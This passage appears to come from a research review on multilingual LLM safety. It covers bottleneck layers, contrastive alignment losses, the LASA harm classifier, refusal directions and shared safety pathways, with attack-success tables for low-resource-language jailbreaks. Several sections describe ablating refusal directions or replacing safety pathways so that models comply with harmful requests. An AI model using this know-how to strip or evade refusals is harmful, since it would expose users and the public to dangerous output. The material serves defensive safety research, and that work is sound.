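| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 42 | 65.6% |

Their conclusion that the bottleneck moves with the depth of the model is only roughly true. The bottleneck is at layer 29 in both of the larger Qwen2.5 models, although one has 16 more layers than the other. Its relative depth falls with model size in Qwen2.5 but rises in Qwen3. A developer who wants to find this layer should therefore measure it, which requires translated prompts but no training. The translations needn't be especially good, since the bottleneck stayed in about the same place in Llama when Google Translate or NLLB replaced GPT-4o.

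Other measures of alignment also peak in the middle layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compared the five nearest neighbours of each English sentence with those of its translation, and the overlap was greatest in the middle layers. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used the last-token states of 5,260 English–Chinese sentence pairs to calculate how much higher the average cosine similarity was for translations than for unrelated pairs. The difference was largest in the middle layers of all four models tested.

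Wu and colleagues also show why translations separate again afterwards. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer to see which word that layer's hidden state is closest to. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word from about layer 17 until layer 31, and the Chinese word became more probable only at the very end. The final states for Chinese and English must differ because the model has to produce different words, even if those words mean the same.

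### Moving the loss up and down

A loss computed at layer 8 trains only the first eight layers, because the later layers aren't used to compute it. Those later layers can still process the aligned states differently depending on the language. A loss at the last layer trains the whole network, but no later layer can restore information that the alignment has removed.

Liu and Niehues tried their contrastive loss at layers 8, 16 and 32 of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. Slot-filling scores are F1, and scores for translation from English are COMET. The last column in each half is the standard deviation of the gains across transfer languages, so a lower number means more even gains.

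| Layer of the loss | Slot filling, transfer languages | Spread of gains | Translation, transfer languages | Spread of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | – | 79.6 | – |
| 8 | 58.0 | 2.9 | 80.1 | 5.6 |
| 16 | 61.7 | 2.6 | 80.7 | 3.7 |
| 32 | 62.0 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 4.2 |

Layer 8 is clearly a poor choice, since aligning it made slot filling worse than no alignment. The top layer (32) was slightly better on slot filling and the middle layer (16) slightly better on translation. Liu and Niehues prefer the middle layer mainly because its gains were more even. The loss at layer 16 also affected more of the network, improving retrieval at that layer and several before it, while the loss at layer 32 affected little besides the last layer.

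Zheng and colleagues, whose models learned facts about Singaporean culture in English, fine-tuned only the bottom, middle or top layers of Gemma-7B instead of varying where they applied a loss. Training the middle layers (9 to 19) gave the most answers free of factual errors in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Training the top layers came second, ahead of training the full model, and training only the bottom layers lowered performance. Han and colleagues changed hidden states without training. Moving them towards English improved answers to general-knowledge questions most at layer 20, while moving them towards the local language improved answers to culture-specific questions most at layer 28. Knowledge that is the same everywhere thus seems easier to share between languages in the middle layers, while knowledge that depends on the place seems easier to adjust in later layers.

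The last layer worked best for refusal, the behaviour of interest here, when Bu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the MLC loss at a range of depths. As they moved the loss towards the output, the average safety rate and the pairwise agreement (PAG) rose substantially, then levelled off in the final layers. Accuracy on MMMLU-lite, a short version of the translated exam, was highest with the loss in the middle-to-late layers and dropped with the loss at the last layer. English accuracy stayed about the same at every depth.

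They recommend middle layers as a better balance between safety and multilingual ability, although their main results use the last layer. The experiment covered one model, but it deserves more weight on this question than the slot-filling scores because it is the only one of these experiments that applied an alignment loss at different layers and measured refusal.

A loss could also be applied at the layer where a model's representations of translations start to diverge. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) applies the logit lens to English and Arabic versions of the same text and computes the KL divergence between the two sets of word probabilities at each layer. Training then reduces the divergence at the first layer where it is at least one standard deviation above its average. Like every word-by-word comparison, this loss has a drawback for a chatbot's refusals,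 because it penalises the model for preparing an Arabic word after an Arabic prompt.

### How LASA works

LASA (Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment) starts from the premise that the model already groups prompts by meaning at the bottleneck, so a test for harmfulness learned there in a few languages should work in others. Unlike the methods above, LASA has no loss that pulls translations together.

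Yang and colleagues first use silhouette scores to locate the bottleneck layer. They then freeze the model and train a small neural network, the Safety Semantic Interpreter, on the hidden states at that layer to classify prompts as harmful or benign. The network adds well under 1% to the model's parameters, and its training data cover English, Chinese and Korean.

In the last stage, they fine-tune the model to respond in line with the classifier's verdict. They mostly use KTO, a preference method that learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable instead of matched pairs. Their equations condition the model on the classifier's numerical output, but the implementation is simpler. If the classifier detects harm, the system supplies text before the model starts its answer. This text begins "Harmful query detected. I should refuse this request" and goes on to call for a safe response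 in the user's language. Otherwise, generation proceeds as usual.

The safety prompts come from PKU-SafeRLHF, which Bu and colleagues also used, and the general prompts come from UltraFeedback. GPT-4o wrote explicit refusals to the harmful prompts and translated them into Chinese and Korean. LASA therefore needs responses in each training language, whereas MLC needs them only in English. But LASA trains on no Swahili or Bengali data, not even translated prompts, although Yang and colleagues used prompts in both languages to analyse the bottleneck.

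### Results in languages without safety training

Yang and colleagues tested LASA on MultiJail and on a translated version of HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates for Swahili, Bengali and the average of ten languages. The KTO and ORPO models were trained with the same preference methods and on the same three languages as LASA, but without its classifier.

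| | Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | Llama, HarmBench | Qwen2.5-7B, MultiJail | Qwen, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Swahili** | | | | |
| Untrained | 46 | 58 | 56 | 86 |
| KTO | 19 | 25 | 57 | 73 |
| ORPO | 28 | 23 | 45 | 56 |
| LASA | 8 | 16 | 13 | 25 |
| **Bengali** | | | | |
| Untrained | 39 | 65 | 27 | 52 |
| KTO | 9 | 15 | 11 | 28 |
| ORPO | 13 | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| LASA | 5 | 17 | 5 | 16 |
| **Average** | | | | |
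| Untrained | 21.0 | 28.4 | 12.5 | 25.1 |
| KTO | 3.4 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 13.5 |
| ORPO | 5.1 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| LASA | 1.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 5.6 |

On Qwen, LASA cut the success rate of Swahili MultiJail attacks from 56% to 13%, while ordinary training in three other languages left about half of them successful. LASA's advantage is much smaller elsewhere, so most of the improvement in the averages comes from Swahili. On the Bengali HarmBench prompts, ORPO did slightly better than LASA on both models.

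The measurements are also least reliable in Swahili. Yang and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and found 96.5% correct overall but only 80% correct in Swahili. Their judge could choose only "safe" or "unsafe", so it had to give incoherent answers one of those labels. Bu and colleagues allowed a third verdict, "invalid", and measured 30.8% attack success for the same untrained model on the same benchmark. One of the Swahili answers that Yang and colleagues present as a success for Qwen translates as "Peacefully and without loss, I have not been given any instructions", followed by a mention of firearms. This answer is harmless, but it is weak evidence that the model understood the request and declined it.

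Replacing KTO with SFT or ORPO in the last stage made little difference. The next table shows the attack success rate, averaged over the two benchmarks, for each method alone and inside LASA.

| Training method | Llama, alone | Llama, with LASA | Qwen, alone | Qwen, with LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 4.0 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| KTO | 4.4 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 4.1 |
| ORPO | 4.7 | 2.9 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

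The classifier and its sentence improved all six combinations, so the gain does not depend on a particular training method. The average also stayed at about 4% in larger Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

### When the classifier can recognise harm

A classifier at the bottleneck can only use what the model has understood by then. Yang and colleagues compared the classifier's accuracy on Swahili prompts with the model's Swahili accuracy on MMLU, and fitted the curve

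$$\text{Acc}^{\text{safety}} = c\left(1 - a\,e^{-b\,\text{Acc}^{\text{MMLU}}}\right)$$

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are constants estimated from the data. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, so a small improvement in a model's Swahili should help the classifier a lot when the model is weak and very little when it is already competent. For the Qwen2.5 models, the curve accounts for almost all of the variation (R² = 0.988). But Yang and colleagues list only six sizes of Qwen2.5, and a curve with three adjustable constants can easily fit a handful of points. Further fits covering Thai and Qwen3 had an average R² of about 0.90. The general relationship is plausible, and it implies that LASA will help least in the languages in which the model is weakest.

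The emoji test uses prompts whose meaning is harder to extract. In the easier prompts, emojis replace individual words in a request, such as a request to write a program that spreads malware. In the harder ones, the reader has to infer the request from a loosely connected series of emojis. LASA reduced attack success from 29% to 3% on the easier prompts and from 33% to 11% on the harder ones. In one failure, a string of emojis stood for a question about buying illegal drugs online, and the model explained them as symbols of risk assessment.

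Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to harm that becomes apparent only after several steps of reasoning, too late for a classifier in the middle of the network. This explanation is sensible, but plain ORPO, which doesn't use the classifier, reached 3% on the easier prompts and 4% on the harder ones. It therefore did at least as well as training with the classifier on both kinds of prompt, which counts against the claim that the bottleneck makes safety generalise to new forms of expression.

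The classifier may also do worse on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Yang and colleagues studied only requests that were unambiguously harmful or benign. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) tested how well hidden states separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that look similar. It measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. With these similar-looking prompts, AUROC fell by less than 0.04 in high-resource languages but by 0.20 to 0.42 in low-resource ones. The study did not test LASA's classifier, but if the same holds for it, LASA would either miss harmful Swahili prompts or make the model refuse harmless ones. None of LASA's published tests measures refusals of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

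### The added sentence and the choice of layer

Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on four other layers of Llama-3.1-8B, two nearer the input and two nearer the output, to show that the bottleneck matters. Attack success was lowest at the bottleneck and rose with distance from it in both directions. Attack success was 8.0% with the classifier at the last layer, compared with 4.4% for KTO, the best baseline, which has no classifier.

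But every version of the system also uses the sentence to instruct the model, and moving the classifier changes how often that sentence appears before the right prompts. The experiment shows that harm is easier to detect at the bottleneck in languages the classifier was not trained on. It doesn't show that changing the model's representations there would make the model safer than changing them elsewhere. Triggering the same sentence with a different detector, such as a separate safety classifier that first translates the prompt into English, could separate the two effects, but Yang and colleagues report no such test. If that detector worked as well, the benefit would come from accurate detection and an explicit instruction, and the layer would matter only because detecting harm there takes little compute.

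The sentence may also explain why using a last-layer classifier can work worse than using none. In the final stage, the model is trained to refuse harmful prompts with the sentence present. If the classifier then misses a harmful Swahili prompt, the sentence is absent, and the model may answer for that reason. A model trained with plain KTO has no such sentence to depend on.

The result has some independent support as a claim about detection. *Minionese* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of three models at every layer. In most languages, the classifiers separated harmful from harmless prompts well from the early layers onwards, but in Yoruba and Zulu they were close to chance in the late layers. To test which layers affect refusal, Aziz and colleagues removed their harmfulness direction from the hidden states at a single layer at a time and measured how many harmful prompts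 the model still refused. Refusals fell most at layer 15 in Qwen2.5-7B, where they almost disappeared, at layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, and at layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. In Qwen and Llama, this is four layers before the bottleneck.

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) seems to contradict this. It looked for the internal features most strongly associated with harmful and harmless prompts in eight languages. Both kinds peaked in the late layers in every language for Qwen and Gemma, and in five of the eight for Llama. However, a signal can be strong in each language without being shared across languages. In Yang and colleagues' plots of Llama's hidden states, harmful prompts in English and Swahili form one cluster in the middle layers. In the late layers, the two languages have separate clusters, each with its own visible boundary between harmful and benign prompts. A classifier trained on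 late-layer states from English prompts could therefore work well in English and still fail in Swahili.

Detecting harm and acting on it are also separate steps. Aziz and colleagues checked which step had failed for the harmful prompts that still got answers after their intervention. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of these prompts. In Qwen, it had correctly flagged 68% of them, but the model answered anyway. LASA's last stage addresses this second problem by training the model to refuse when the sentence appears, which is probably one reason it works well on Qwen.

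### Reading a layer and reshaping one

LASA's poor result at the last layer and MLC's good one are compatible because the two methods use the layer differently. LASA trains its classifier on a frozen model, so the classifier depends on how that model already arranges its hidden states. At the last layer, the hidden states are grouped by language, so there is no reason to expect a boundary learned from English, Chinese and Korean to fit the Swahili group. The bottleneck is almost by definition the best layer for training such a classifier.

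MLC doesn't need translations to be close at the start, because its loss is meant to bring them together. The number of layers after the aligned one matters more. If the loss acts at layer 19 of 28, nine more layers process the result, and in each of them the last token also draws on the states of the earlier Swahili tokens, which the loss does not align. English and Swahili prompts can therefore enter these layers with the same last-token state and still lead to different answers. If the loss acts at the last layer, only the output step remains.

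This would explain why Bu and colleagues found that safety improved with depth. It would also explain the loss of multilingual accuracy at the very end, where differences between languages are useful. Neither paper reports a simple test of this, which would be to train LASA's classifier on the last layer of a model already trained with MLC. If MLC has merged the language groups, the classifier should work in Swahili there too.

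### What equal states at the last layer imply

At the last layer, the connection between hidden states and answers is exact. Let **h** be the final-layer state of the last prompt token. As Wu and colleagues set out, the model multiplies this state by an output matrix *O*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Including the normalisation step *N* that models such as Llama and Qwen apply first,

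$$P(\text{first token} \mid x) = \text{softmax}\big(O\,N(\mathbf{h})\big)$$

Nothing else about the prompt enters this formula. If the English and Swahili versions of a prompt have the same **h**, they give every possible first token the same probability:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{en}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{sw}} \;\Rightarrow\; P(\cdot \mid x_{\text{en}}) = P(\cdot \mid x_{\text{sw}})$$

The two states only need to point in the same direction to lead to practically the same probabilities, because the normalisation divides a vector by its overall size. A very low MLC loss achieves this if it acts directly on the hidden states and their cosine is positive.

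Suppose the model starts its English refusal to "How can I steal a car?" with "I" 90% of the time. After perfect alignment, it also starts its reply to "Ninawezaje kuiba gari?" with "I" 90% of the time. The Swahili prompt now gets the opening of a refusal, but in English. The guarantee covers only this first token, because the model chooses the second from a new state that depends on both the Swahili prompt and the "I". But a reply that begins in English will usually continue in English, and Bu and colleagues observed that their trained model often answers in English when the prompt is in a low-resource language.

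The same property makes aligning the last layer effective for safety, but it also creates a risk that the model will reply in the wrong language. It also explains why safety training in English is enough to teach refusals. DPO makes an English refusal likely from the state that the English prompt produces, and alignment gives the Swahili prompt that same state.

In practice, Bu and colleagues apply the loss to a learned projection of **h** rather than **h** itself, which weakens the conclusion. They describe the projection as mapping the hidden state to a space with fewer dimensions, so it must remove some differences between hidden states. Two states that differ only in those ways have equal projections and minimize the loss, but the output step can still assign different probabilities to their first tokens.

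A model whose hidden state has only two numbers, r and e, shows the effect. Let r be positive for refusing and negative for complying, and let e be positive for English and negative for Swahili. The output matrix has four tokens. "I" and "Siwezi" open a refusal in English and Swahili, and "First" and "Kwanza" open a set of instructions. The scores are r + e for "I", r − e for "Siwezi", −r + e for "First" and −r − e for "Kwanza".

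| Prompt and training | Hidden state | Most probable first token |
|---|---|---|
| English | (2, 2) | "I", 96% |
| Swahili, before alignment | (−2, −2) | "Kwanza", 96% |
| Swahili, after aligning both numbers | (2, 2) | "I", 96% |
| Swahili, after aligning only the first | (2, −2) | "Siwezi", 96% |

The last row is the ideal result, a refusal in Swahili. A projection that keeps the first number and discards the second would allow it. However, the MLC loss doesn't determine which number the projection discards. Before alignment, the English and Swahili states differ in both numbers, so discarding the first would lower the loss just as well. Training would then align only the second number and turn the Swahili state into (−2, 2). The most probable first token would be "First", which begins a set of instructions in English.

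This account of the projection is inferred from the equations, and Bu and colleagues did not test it. It fits their comparison of the two versions, in which applying the loss directly to the hidden states gave slightly higher safety and lower multilingual accuracy. The frequent English replies suggest that the projection they trained only partly preserves the language of the answer. Counting the replies in each language, with and without the projection, would test this directly.

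## Does alignment on harmless parallel text carry refusal with it?

Harmless parallel text is much easier to find than translated harmful prompts. If aligning everyday sentences also transferred refusal to Swahili or Pashto, developers would get much of their multilingual safety from training they may want to do anyway. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. Indirect evidence suggests the effect depends on why a model fails to refuse. Harmless text could well help a model that misunderstands a harmful request, but it probably does less for a model that understands the request and answers anyway.

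### Closeness, separation and action

A refusal learned in English can transfer to the Swahili prompt "Ninawezaje kuiba gari?" through the model's hidden states only if three conditions hold. The prompt's hidden state must be close to that of its English version, "How can I steal a car?" (closeness). It must also be separate from those of harmless prompts, such as a question about selling a car (separation). Finally, the later layers must turn it into a refusal, as they do for the English prompt (action).

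Closeness, separation and action can each fail while the other two hold. Closeness fails if every Swahili hidden state lies far from its English counterpart. If harmful and harmless prompts differ in the same direction in both languages, later layers that respond to that direction will still make the model refuse the theft prompt, so closeness isn't strictly necessary. Separation fails if the hidden states for the Swahili questions about stealing and selling a car are both close to the one for the English theft prompt, and the model then refuses both questions. Action can fail when a loss aligns only the last token at a middle layer, because the later layers also draw on earlier tokens that the loss leaves unaligned.

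A harmful prompt's hidden state can be very similar to its translation's and still not be separated from those of harmless prompts. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the first is 10 for every prompt. The second is 2 for the English theft question and −2 for the English selling question. If the Swahili theft question has the state (10, −1), its cosine similarity is 0.96 with the English theft question but 0.995 with the English selling question, and it lies on the harmless side.

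### Why the MLC result leaves the question open

The MLC loss produced the largest gain in refusal from aligning hidden states, but Bu and colleagues took all their translated prompts from a safety dataset. DPO was training the model on the same prompts in English. The loss therefore tied each Swahili prompt to an English prompt that DPO was simultaneously linking to a safe answer, so the model did not have to generalise from everyday sentences to harmful requests.

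They report no run with the MLC loss alone and none with harmless prompts. The table lists the combinations they tested on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the Swahili safety rate for each.

| Translated prompts in the loss | No added English safety training | English DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| Harmless | not tested | not tested |
| From a safety dataset | not tested | 92.8% |

The right-hand column shows that the translated prompts were essential, but not whether their content mattered. In the left-hand column, the MLC loss alone might have spread Qwen's existing behaviour to Swahili, since Qwen already gave safe answers to 93.3% of the English prompts before any of this training. The smaller gains with weaker English training methods suggest that the added safety training contributes something, but they don't show how much.

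### The closest experiments also use harmful prompts

Other successful methods have the same limitation. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* trains on translated queries from XSafety, a benchmark with 200 source queries for each of 14 safety issues. Seven of the issues are ordinary safety scenarios, six are instruction attacks, and one is commonsense safety. The method reduced successful attacks in Swahili without any Swahili training data, but its training queries were mostly about safety, so the result doesn't show whether harmless parallel text would be enough.

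*Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) uses 802 English jailbreak queries with safe responses and translates them into languages such as Chinese, Bengali and Thai. Its training targets neurons involved in safety across languages. Because the training data includes harmful requests, the study does not test whether harmless text alone would carry refusal across languages. Experiments with everyday parallel text, such as Liu and Niehues's, leave this untested too, because they did not include harmful requests in their evaluations.

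### What harmless text can leave undetermined

A simple linear model shows why the content of the parallel text could matter. Suppose training learns a matrix *A* that maps Swahili hidden states to English ones by minimising

$$\sum_{\text{harmless pairs}} \lVert A\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{sw}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{en}} \rVert^2$$

Let **u** be the direction that distinguishes harmful Swahili prompts from harmless ones, and suppose that harmless prompts have no component along it. Then, for any vector **a**,

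$$(A + \mathbf{a}\mathbf{u}^{\top})\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{sw}} = A\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{sw}}$$

for every harmless prompt, because **u**ᵀ**h** is zero. The loss is therefore the same whatever **a** is. Harmful prompts do have a component along **u**, so **a** changes where they land, and harmless training data provide no information about the right value.

Real training is less extreme because it starts from a model that already shares much of its processing between languages, and because everyday text does mention theft and poison, though rarely in requests for help. The argument shows only that a perfect fit on harmless text doesn't guarantee a good fit on harmful prompts.

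*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) applies the same algebra. It calculates a weight change that maps the activations of harmful prompts in low-resource languages onto the safe patterns of high-resource ones. To protect the model's general abilities, it restricts this change to directions that have little effect on harmless data. The method improves safety across languages, so at least some useful corrections to refusal barely affect how the model processes harmless text. Training on such text alone would therefore be unlikely to produce them.

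How much aligning harmless text helps also depends on how the Swahili states differ from the English ones. Suppose a model refuses when a prompt's harmfulness score exceeds 6, and that in English the theft question scores 10 and the selling question 2. If both score 5 points lower in Swahili, at 5 and −3, correcting the shift in the selling question also raises the theft question to 10. But if the Swahili scores are 5 and 2, the selling question already matches, so aligning harmless pairs changes nothing and the theft question stays below the threshold.

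Aziz and colleagues found that scores fell in low-resource languages, and that in Gemma they fell most clearly for harmful prompts. This pattern is closer to the second case. They could often improve a classifier by resetting its threshold with one or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language. For Gemma, examples from one low-resource language worked almost as well for the others, with an average F1 of 0.908 compared with 0.912 for same-language examples. For Llama, the average fell from 0.804 with same-language examples to 0.628 with examples from another language. A few harmful examples may therefore help a lot in some models, but the method used harmful prompts from the start, so this is an argument for including them.

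### High cosines, little shared refusal signal

Closeness is the easiest of the three conditions to measure and to overstate. Hidden states tend to lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated sentences can have a high cosine similarity. For example, if the hidden states of two unrelated sentences share a component of length 10, and each has its own component of length 2 that is perpendicular to the shared one and to the other's, their cosine similarity is 100/104, or about 0.96. Subtracting the shared component before comparing them reduces it to zero.

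In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this problem by comparing differences between groups of prompts. They translated Do-Not-Answer, a dataset of questions that a model should not simply answer, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations and also wrote localised versions with the same intent but more natural local wording. The team then extracted last-token states at layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

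They took the mean state of harmful prompts minus that of safe prompts as the refusal direction, **r**ₑₙ in English and **r**ₗ in each African language, and calculated how much of the English direction each language retained:

$$\text{Retained component} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}^{\top}\mathbf{r}_{\ell}}{\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}^{\top}\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

This is 100% if moving from safe to harmful prompts has the same effect along the English direction in both languages. It is negative if harmful prompts lie further towards the English safe side than safe prompts do. In the table, results for literal translations are before the slash and results for localised prompts are after it.

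| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama exceeded 10%, and half of the literal figures are negative. The cosine between the literal and localised versions was 0.95 to 0.996 in every case. Oppong and colleagues present this as evidence that the two versions have closely related meanings, but it does not measure how close either is to English, since both are in the same African language.

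The cosine is also weak evidence about meaning, because it compares two difference vectors that both subtract the same safe mean. If that mean lies 10 units from each group of harmful prompts and the two groups are 2 units apart, the cosine is 0.98 by geometry alone. The safe mean may well be far away, because it comes from a different dataset. The safe examples came from a general English–Twi translation corpus for Twi, collections of instructions for the other three languages, and a prompt-safety dataset for English.

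These mismatched baselines also make the low retained components harder to interpret. The English direction may partly reflect a difference in style between its two datasets, which a Swahili comparison between other datasets would not reproduce. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless prompts in every language. Their direction, from a neighbouring layer of the same Qwen model, separated harmful from harmless prompts in Swahili and Amharic. This result is hard to reconcile with a retained component of about −1%, and the difference in baselines is a likely reason. The harmful prompts also differ, and some Do-Not-Answer questions, such as whether to sue a competitor for defamation, hardly call for a refusal.

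Oppong and colleagues also calculated the probability that a model would produce any of a list of standard refusals. It averaged about 1% in the four languages, but this misses refusals phrased differently. For example, Llama's reply to a Swahili request for help with a fake bank account began with a statement that it could not open accounts, but included no stock apology. The probability also didn't match the geometry, since it was highest in Hausa, at 3.6% for literal prompts, although Hausa retained almost nothing of the English direction in any model. The study is good evidence that English safety geometry does not automatically appear in these languages, but the size of the gap remains uncertain.

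### Parallel directions with poor separation

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported a more optimistic result in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages, calculated a refusal direction in each, and found that the directions were roughly parallel at the layers that mattered for refusal. However, they had first discarded harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse, so this finding mainly describes cases in which refusal already works.

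They also measured how well harmful and harmless prompts formed separate groups. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts each model complied with, followed by the silhouette score for the two groups.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 / 0.50 | 3.5 / 0.22 | 11.9 / 0.23 | 10.0 / 0.24 | 82.9 / 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 / 0.39 | 13.5 / 0.24 | 14.9 / 0.20 | 21.0 / 0.21 | 74.0 / 0.29 |
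| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 / 0.31 | 1.4 / 0.29 | 3.1 / 0.28 | 4.5 / 0.28 | 56.6 / 0.23 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that parallel directions are not enough for refusal and that poor separation leaves models open to attacks in other languages. The first conclusion is sound, but the second fits only the difference between English and the other languages, not the differences among those languages. By silhouette score, Llama separated harmful from harmless prompts better in Yoruba than in German, yet it complied with 82.9% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. The score depends on distances in all directions, while a later layer may need only one direction to tell the prompts apart.

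The measured separation between harmful and harmless prompts also depends on which harmless prompts are used. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* trained classifiers on English hidden states and applied them unchanged to nine other languages. One test contrasted harmful requests with unrelated everyday instructions. The other used XSTest, which contrasts unsafe requests with similarly worded safe ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The scores below are AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance.

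| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, unrelated | Qwen2.5-7B, similar wording | Aya Expanse 8B, unrelated | Aya Expanse 8B, similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

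In Swahili, the classifier is nearly perfect on the easy test and mediocre on the hard one, XSTest. In Amharic, it falls almost to chance. Shortcuts can help a classifier score well on the easy test, since prompt length alone gives an AUROC of 0.688 on it, compared with 0.534 on XSTest. Aziz and colleagues used harmless prompts of the easy kind, so their evidence that models represent harmfulness in low-resource languages is weaker than it first appears.

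Poor translation could explain part of the drop. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored almost the same when the researchers translated the prompts back into English, yet the drop for Telugu was five to ten times larger than for the other two. This control is useful, but the score measures character overlap across the whole prompt, so a wrong translation of "kill" could reverse the meaning of an XSTest prompt and barely change the score. Languages that need more tokens per word also tended to have larger drops, and nine languages are too few to separate the effects of translation quality and token count.

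Harmless parallel text is most likely to help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones that use similar words. To tell killing a process from killing a person, a model has to understand ordinary words in context, and everyday translations can teach that. Yang and colleagues found that harm detection improves with a model's general ability in Swahili, which is consistent with this. No one has checked whether alignment on everyday sentences raises the Swahili score on this test, although the experiment would require no safety training.

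### Supplying the refusal signal directly

Researchers can test the act of refusing on its own by changing hidden states during generation. When Wang and colleagues removed the English refusal direction, compliance with harmful requests rose sharply in every language. Removing the direction derived from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect. Adding a refusal direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages, but in Gemma it reduced compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%.

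Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts the model complied with.

| Language | Unchanged model | English direction removed | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
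| Belarusian | 24.7 | 99.8 | 1 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 97.7 | 41 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 99.1 | 43 |

Removing the English refusal direction eliminated most of the few refusals the model gave in Bashkir and Tajik, so those refusals seem to depend on the same mechanism as English ones. Adding the direction made the model refuse more than half of the prompts. These results are encouraging for alignment because they suggest that the later layers can produce refusals in languages where they seldom do. But the model still answered about two in five prompts, so it often fails to refuse even when the direction is present.

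The direction may have been applied too weakly. Aziz and colleagues found that low-resource languages needed more of it before refusals peaked, and Ivanova reports only one strength. The signal may also be at a different depth. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it. Their similarity peaked around layers 35 to 40, while for Tajik the peak was around layers 20 to 25. A loss applied at one fixed layer could miss both peaks.

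None of this shows that the model recognised the requests as harmful. Adding a refusal direction can also make a model refuse harmless prompts, and neither study reports how often that happened in the low-resource languages. Ivanova's evidence comes from one model and from translations she checked through related languages, and she was least confident in the Bashkir ones.

### Shared features and shared pathways

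If a model uses the same internal components for refusal across languages, aligning the languages' hidden states should help those components produce refusals. *When Safety Speaks a Language* looked for shared components with sparse autoencoders, which represent a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many. For each of eight languages, the researchers selected the five features most strongly associated with harmful responses and the five most associated with harmless ones.

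In Llama and Gemma, languages shared these features most in the middle layers, but the features predicted safety best in the late layers. English was the most isolated language in the late layers. The cosine between its safety features and those of any other language was at most 0.09 in Llama, 0.25 in Qwen and 0.10 in Gemma, while Arabic and Russian reached 0.68 for harm features in Qwen. This is a potential problem for methods that use English as the anchor. However, five features are a small sample, and none of the eight languages is as poorly resourced as Swahili or Pashto.

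The study also found that safety features and language-identity features overlap in Llama and Qwen, especially in late layers, but much less in Gemma. In one test, the researchers switched off Vietnamese harmless features at layer 19 and replaced Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. The share of output lines in Vietnamese fell by 0.4 percentage points in Llama, 5 in Gemma and 61 in Qwen. A loss that removes differences between languages could therefore disturb safety features in Qwen even if it is applied only to harmless text. It is unclear whether that would increase or reduce refusals.

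Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *Who Bridges Safety?* that refusal in other languages depends on components shared with English. They first looked for neurons that contributed strongly to refusals of 802 jailbreak queries, and excluded those that also ranked highly on 1,000 ordinary queries. They then built "safety pathways" by linking neurons in neighbouring layers if they tended to be active together on harmful prompts, or if changing one clearly changed the other. To test the part of these pathways that each language shares with English, they replaced its activations with the average for harmless prompts.

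| Model and test | Attack success before, % | Random pathways replaced, % | Shared pathways replaced, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 31.4 | 31.2 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 43.9 | 41.1 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 32.5 | 32.3 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 43.9 | 44.1 | 79.0 |

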